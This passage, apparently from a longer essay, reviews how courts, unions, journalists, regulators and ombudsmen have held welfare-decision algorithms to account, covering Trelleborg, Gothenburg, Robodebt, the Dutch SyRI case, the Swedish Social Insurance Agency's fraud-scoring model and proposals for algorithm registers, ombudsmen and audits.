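The label fit Trelleborg better, because caseworkers there met every new applicant and took over when somebody's situation changed. But the monthly decisions took less than a minute each, and it is hard to see what a civil servant contributed to them. The audit showed that the official formally responsible for Gothenburg's placements had never seen them. The school authority had made only a few spot checks, partly because it worried that administrators would be tempted to alter individual placements.

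Vinge and Fjaestad doubt that the distinction means much, because employees often find it hard to reject what the software proposes. A court could still test it by asking whether the employee saw the proposal, had time to assess it and had ever changed one. The authorities hold the records needed to answer these questions, which is another reason to make them prove that a person made the decision.

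Since July 2022 municipalities have been allowed to automate their decisions. The union criticised the change because it thought the rules on how to automate were inadequate. Plaintiffs can no longer win just by showing that software made a municipal decision, which was one of Kronblad's main arguments, but they can still argue that the code misapplies the law. A municipality also has less reason to deny that it automates, but it still has some. According to the union's handbook, authorities have to tell people when a decision is automated, let them contest it and have a person review it if they ask. A municipality that calls its software "decision support" can argue that these duties do not apply.

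### When a lawsuit does work

The best-known success in court comes from Australia, where the government used a system called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments supposedly paid in error. Tribunal decisions, news reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee all failed to stop it. A class action then led to a settlement in which the government agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars and withdraw over a billion dollars' worth of debt notices. Fraser and Stardust (2025) start from this case in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, for which they interviewed 20 Australian litigators, academics and campaigners about suing over automated decisions.

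Almost all of them thought lawsuits had some role. The litigators were the most enthusiastic, while others saw lawsuits as a last resort or a stopgap until better regulation arrived. Fraser and Stardust treat litigation as one tool among several, and say it can also draw attention to an injustice and support a campaign for new laws. They warn that it is expensive and poorly suited to addressing collective harm. Even the Robodebt case set no binding precedent, because the parties settled before a judge could rule on the law.

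One of the academics, David Lindsay, objected that lawsuits come after the damage. The settlement could at least return money to people who had lost it, but in Gothenburg, several hundred children spent all their lower secondary years at schools where a correctly coded algorithm would not have placed them.

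## Collective and institutional accountability: protest, unions, regulators and an ombudsman

British students got a much quicker result than the parents in Gothenburg. In August 2020 they spent a weekend protesting outside the Department for Education, chanting "Fuck the Algorithm". Their A-level exams, which decide university places, had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and an algorithm had calculated their grades from each student's ranking and the school's past results. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had expected. Critics said the method favoured private schools in affluent areas and held back good students at weak schools. The government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' estimates. Kaun opens her article on the Trelleborg disputes with this episode.

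The students had advantages that most benefit claimants lack. They all got their results at the same time and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. The government also had a replacement ready, whereas Gothenburg would have had to redo every school placement. Recipients of social assistance apply one by one, and many don't want their neighbours to know. They usually need journalists, unions or other "institutions of power", as Kaun calls them, to act on their behalf.

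The union Akademikerförbundet SSR took on this role in Trelleborg. In her 2026 essay, Kaun adds that the Parliamentary Ombudsmen (JO) sided with the union and demanded that the municipality release the material. It was a victory on principle, since JO cannot force anyone to comply.

A union must also protect its own members. The software in Trelleborg greatly reduced the number of caseworkers handling these applications, so the union had a reason to object even if every applicant got the right decision. Staff and claimants both benefit from transparency, because a caseworker who does not understand a system cannot explain it. But their interests could conflict if the software were faster and more generous than the people it replaced.

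### When there is no rule to point to

Kaun's essay suggests that people will need this kind of help more as the technology changes. She starts with the sociologist Max Weber, who considered bureaucracy the best form of administration because trained officials follow open rules regardless of whom they know. Software that follows fixed rules fits this ideal. Generative AI instead learns patterns from large amounts of data and predicts the next element in a sequence, such as the next word in a text. Kaun argues that it brings a new logic into bureaucracy, in which probability replaces rules.

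Kaun calls this a logic of illusion, adapting an idea from the media scholar Simone Natale. People believe a machine is intelligent because it imitates human language and because they cannot see how it arrived at its answer. This leads to a technology that is easier to use but harder to explain, which Kaun calls a transparency paradox. In Trelleborg, Vinge could ask for the decision tree, but a language model has no such tree. It can generate a fluent justification on request, but that text is another prediction and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

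Kaun's examples are less dramatic than this argument. The Swedish Public Employment Service introduced an internal chatbot called Dolly in 2025, British officials use Redbox to find old documents and decisions, and American federal employees have a chatbot that drafts emails and summarises texts. None involves a language model deciding whether somebody gets a benefit, and the scandals she describes all involve older technology. Kaun qualifies her claim accordingly, writing that the new logic arrives "at least potentially".

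Her argument applies better to risk scores, which also replace rules with probabilities. People can still ask what data such a model uses, whom it selects and how often it is wrong. No claimant can answer the last two questions from her own case, because doing so takes thousands of cases.

### The Dutch scandals

The worst example in the essay comes from the Netherlands. Between 2012 and 2019 the Dutch state refused benefits to about 30,000 people and made some of them repay money they had already received. Its system for assessing fraud risk used variables such as dual citizenship and a "foreign-sounding name". Kaun cites reports of people who lost custody of their children or attempted suicide after getting into serious financial trouble. The racial profiling came to light in 2021.

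Several Dutch authorities also shared data through a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to detect benefit fraud. In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The plaintiffs, whom Kaun does not name, were a coalition of civil society organisations joined by the trade union federation FNV. They successfully challenged the system as a whole, as Kronblad tried to do in Gothenburg.

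Kaun concludes from such cases that AI in government is a political project that affects some groups much more than others. She wants an open, inclusive and democratic discussion of what the technology is for. Drawing on the sociologist Noortje Marres, she writes that the public took part in earlier debates over nuclear power and genetically modified food, while experts now discuss AI behind closed doors. She is probably right that more people should take part, but a court ended SyRI after organisations with lawyers sued; public discussion did not.

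### The Social Insurance Agency's fraud model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) had used machine learning to look for benefit fraud since at least 2013. One of its models scored parents who applied for temporary parental benefit, which pays them to stay at home with a sick child. The agency automatically referred those with the highest scores to investigators who suspected fraud from the start. According to Amnesty International's press release *Sweden* (2024), these investigators can search a person's social media accounts, get data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

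In October 2021 the journalists' organisation Lighthouse Reports (2024) asked the agency for information about its algorithms, and the agency refused. Over the next three years Lighthouse Reports sent dozens of requests, nearly all unsuccessful, and went to court twice. The agency said that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and were told that the figures were confidential. A senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about one of the reporters and forgot to remove him from the email.

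The reporters eventually requested and obtained the data from the Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF), which supervises the agency. The inspectorate had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat people equally, a conclusion the agency rejected. The agency had refused to release the same dataset, so the reporters could get it under the principle of public access only because a second authority had a copy.

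Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The table shows how many times as likely the model was to select people from one group as from another:

| Group | Compared with | All applicants | Applicants who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 |
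| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 | Over 3 |
| Income below the median | Income above the median | Nearly 3 | Over 3 |

These figures alone do not prove discrimination, because a group that makes more mistakes will justifiably be suspected more often. Another common test, which Lighthouse Reports says governments often prefer, measures how often the model was right about the people it selected. By this measure, the model was slightly less accurate for women than for men, but more accurate for people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree than for their comparison groups.

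The random sample shows how often each group actually makes mistakes. Women made mistakes no more often than men. All four groups made up a larger share of the people the model selected than of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes. This is strong evidence about how the model worked in 2017, but weaker evidence about later versions, because the agency refused to release its newer evaluations.

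The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a person always makes the final decision. It also told Computer Weekly in 2024 that the system complied fully with Swedish law and that everybody entitled to a benefit would get it, whether or not they were flagged. But the agency delayed payments during investigations, and the reporters spoke to parents who could not cover basic expenses as a result.

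The argument for secrecy is partly convincing, because someone who knew exactly which variables the model used might be able to avoid suspicion. But the agency also withheld the total number of people the model had flagged and its error rate for women, and it is much harder to see how those figures could help a fraudster.

### A regulator opens a case and closes it

On 27 November 2024, the day the investigation came out, Amnesty International demanded that the agency immediately stop using the system and warned of a scandal like the Dutch one. Amnesty had reviewed the reporters' methods before publication, so its statement added public pressure but did not independently confirm the findings.

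The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), which enforces data protection law, opened a review of the agency in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason for the review. IMY asked how the agency selected people, what data it used and whether it had assessed the effects on privacy. IMY could require the agency to answer, which a journalist could not, and it could issue a reprimand, order changes or in some cases impose a fine.

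On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to use it again. IMY closed the case on 18 November because there was no longer anything to review, so its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), does not settle whether the model was legal. IMY's documents show that the agency withdrew the model in the summer, during the review, whereas Kaun's essay places the withdrawal in the autumn, when a review was about to begin.

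The agency gave other reasons for stopping. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency also now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. These explanations may be true, but the review probably mattered too, given the timing. The agency had kept the model after the inspectorate's criticism in 2018 and after its own data protection officer warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people. It stopped using the model within two months of a letter from an authority that could fine it.

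This was only a partial success for the parents. The model no longer scores them, but those it wrongly flagged got no ruling they could use to claim compensation. The agency also avoided a decision that might have limited its other models. IMY could have kept investigating the model's past use. By closing the case, it showed other authorities that they can end a review by switching a system off.

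Swedish social insurance still uses risk scoring. In a 2026 plan for the government, Försäkringskassan described an existing risk profile for sickness benefit, with a combined check that it had used since October 2025. A risk profile does not have to involve machine learning, but it raises the same question of whom it selects. An official inquiry has proposed that the agency develop its use of data against fraud and error. The Swedish Institute for Human Rights (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) welcomes this proposal in its response, *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, but warns of poor transparency and discriminatory results.

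TCO, a confederation of Swedish unions, has asked for follow-up of how Försäkringskassan selects benefit cases for reassessment, so that the agency does not target certain groups without good reason. The inspectorate published a new report on automation and AI in social insurance in 2026. According to Försäkringskassan's *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026), the inspectorate warned that politicians may expect more automation than the authorities can deliver, and made no recommendations to the agency.

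### Three conditions and a sceptical reviewer

Kaun and Masso's *The Data Welfare State* is more ambitious than any of these measures. Its chapter on resistance is titled "(Re-)Configuring Data Welfare", and the book concludes that data welfare is impossible without real welfare, a focus on people and public data infrastructures. In her final report to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, Kaun wrote that the alternative she imagined would rest on justice, non-discrimination, universalism and respect for people's different capabilities.

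The first condition matters because better software cannot make up for a benefit that is too low to live on. The third fits Kaun's concern that the Nordic public sector depends heavily on companies like Microsoft for cloud services and AI tools. But public ownership does not guarantee openness, since the Social Insurance Agency, a public authority, denied reporters access for three years.

Assem Hemmat finds the book's conclusion unconvincing. He argues that Kaun and Masso offer "bold visions" instead of explaining how change would happen, and that their own evidence that people have little power over the system undermines their call to "retool" it. He also suspects them of romanticising the welfare state as it was before data. In his view, many of the frictions they describe are old bureaucratic failures that the new technology has merely exposed.

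Assem Hemmat's main criticism is fair. The three conditions describe a goal but do not identify who would make a reluctant agency accept it. But evidence that individuals are weak is also a good reason to want stronger institutions, so the call for reform does not contradict the rest of the book. Hemmat is less persuasive when he argues that Kaun and Masso mostly study experiments and that the data welfare state does not yet fully exist. Trelleborg has automated decisions since 2017, and the Social Insurance Agency scored applicants for about twelve years.

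### An ombudsman and a register

The AUTO-WELF research project has made more practical proposals. It spent three years studying welfare automation in Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden, partly through workshops with caseworkers and people affected by the systems. Södertörn University lists Kaun as project manager. The project developed its policy brief, *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, with AlgorithmWatch. The brief names no individual authors, so its recommendations are the project's and may not match Kaun's views in every detail.

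The project first recommends that the EU require authorities to include caseworkers and citizens when they design a system. At present both groups usually encounter a system only once it is finished and expensive to change. Some residents feel that they already help develop public software, though not by choice. One participant in Kaun's focus groups complained that chatbots learn from each new case "at my expense". Including residents in the design process would be better, but authorities could still ignore what they said.

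A European register would let people find out which systems exist. It would cover the whole public sector, including simple software that falls outside the AI Act and systems that caseworkers operate, so an authority could not leave a system out by calling it "decision support". Kaun notes that Helsinki and Amsterdam already have algorithm registers. AUTO-WELF calls for a duty of documentation to keep the European register current. In Sweden, this duty would also create records that people could request, since the right of access covers only documents that exist.

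Parents would have learned from a register that the Social Insurance Agency was scoring them, but not necessarily how, because the agency could still have claimed secrecy for the details. AUTO-WELF also proposes an Algorithm Ombudsman in each member state to represent the people affected, protect their rights and collect their experiences. The ombudsman could notice when many similar people had the same complaint.

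The brief does not specify what powers this ombudsman would have. An office that could only criticise would have the same weakness as JO. The ombudsman would need access to code and outcome data, even when these are secret, and should be able to finish an investigation after an authority has withdrawn the system. Sweden might achieve much the same by strengthening IMY. An inquiry has proposed making IMY responsible for supervising some uses of AI under the AI Act, according to Försäkringskassan's *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026).

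AUTO-WELF's other two proposals are more modest. It proposes EU funding for research that academics carry out with civil society and unions, which could spare reporters from spending three years on a single agency. It also proposes that reforms suit local conditions, because welfare states differ. *Governing the automated welfare state* (Blom Lussi, Larsson and colleagues, 2024), which Kaun co-wrote, found that even authorities within Sweden vary in how they understand AI ethics and discrimination. This variation is a reason to have a common standard that an outsider checks.

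### Auditing the algorithm

Vinge and Fjaestad want this outsider to be an auditor, similar to a company's auditor. They argue that an impartial body should check that an algorithm "does what it says it does – and nothing else". They write that even experts cannot read through millions of lines of code. They admit that the task is large, since ordinary auditing employs tens of thousands of people in Sweden, but they expect the cost to be a fraction of the benefits of automation.

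Vinge is not neutral, because he filed the complaint about Trelleborg and works for the union that published the book with FEPS. Kaun contributed a chapter to the book, so the calls for more scrutiny from the union, Vinge and Kaun are not independent of each other. Gothenburg provides better evidence for audits. The city's own auditors found the errors that Kronblad had been unable to prove in court, but they reported almost a year after the placements, when the children were already at the wrong schools. An audit before the launch would have been far more useful.

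What the auditor checks also matters, because a fraud model can do exactly what its owner claims and still select too many innocent women. After the inspectorate's criticism, the Social Insurance Agency designed its own fairness test. A group failed the first step only if its share among the people the model selected was at least double or at most half its share in the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. The 2017 data would have passed the whole procedure.

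An auditor needs a standard that the authority did not write, and the power to make the authority change or stop a system that fails. In 2018, the Social Insurance Inspectorate was independent and had the right data. It tested the agency's model and published a critical report, but the agency kept scoring parents for another seven years.
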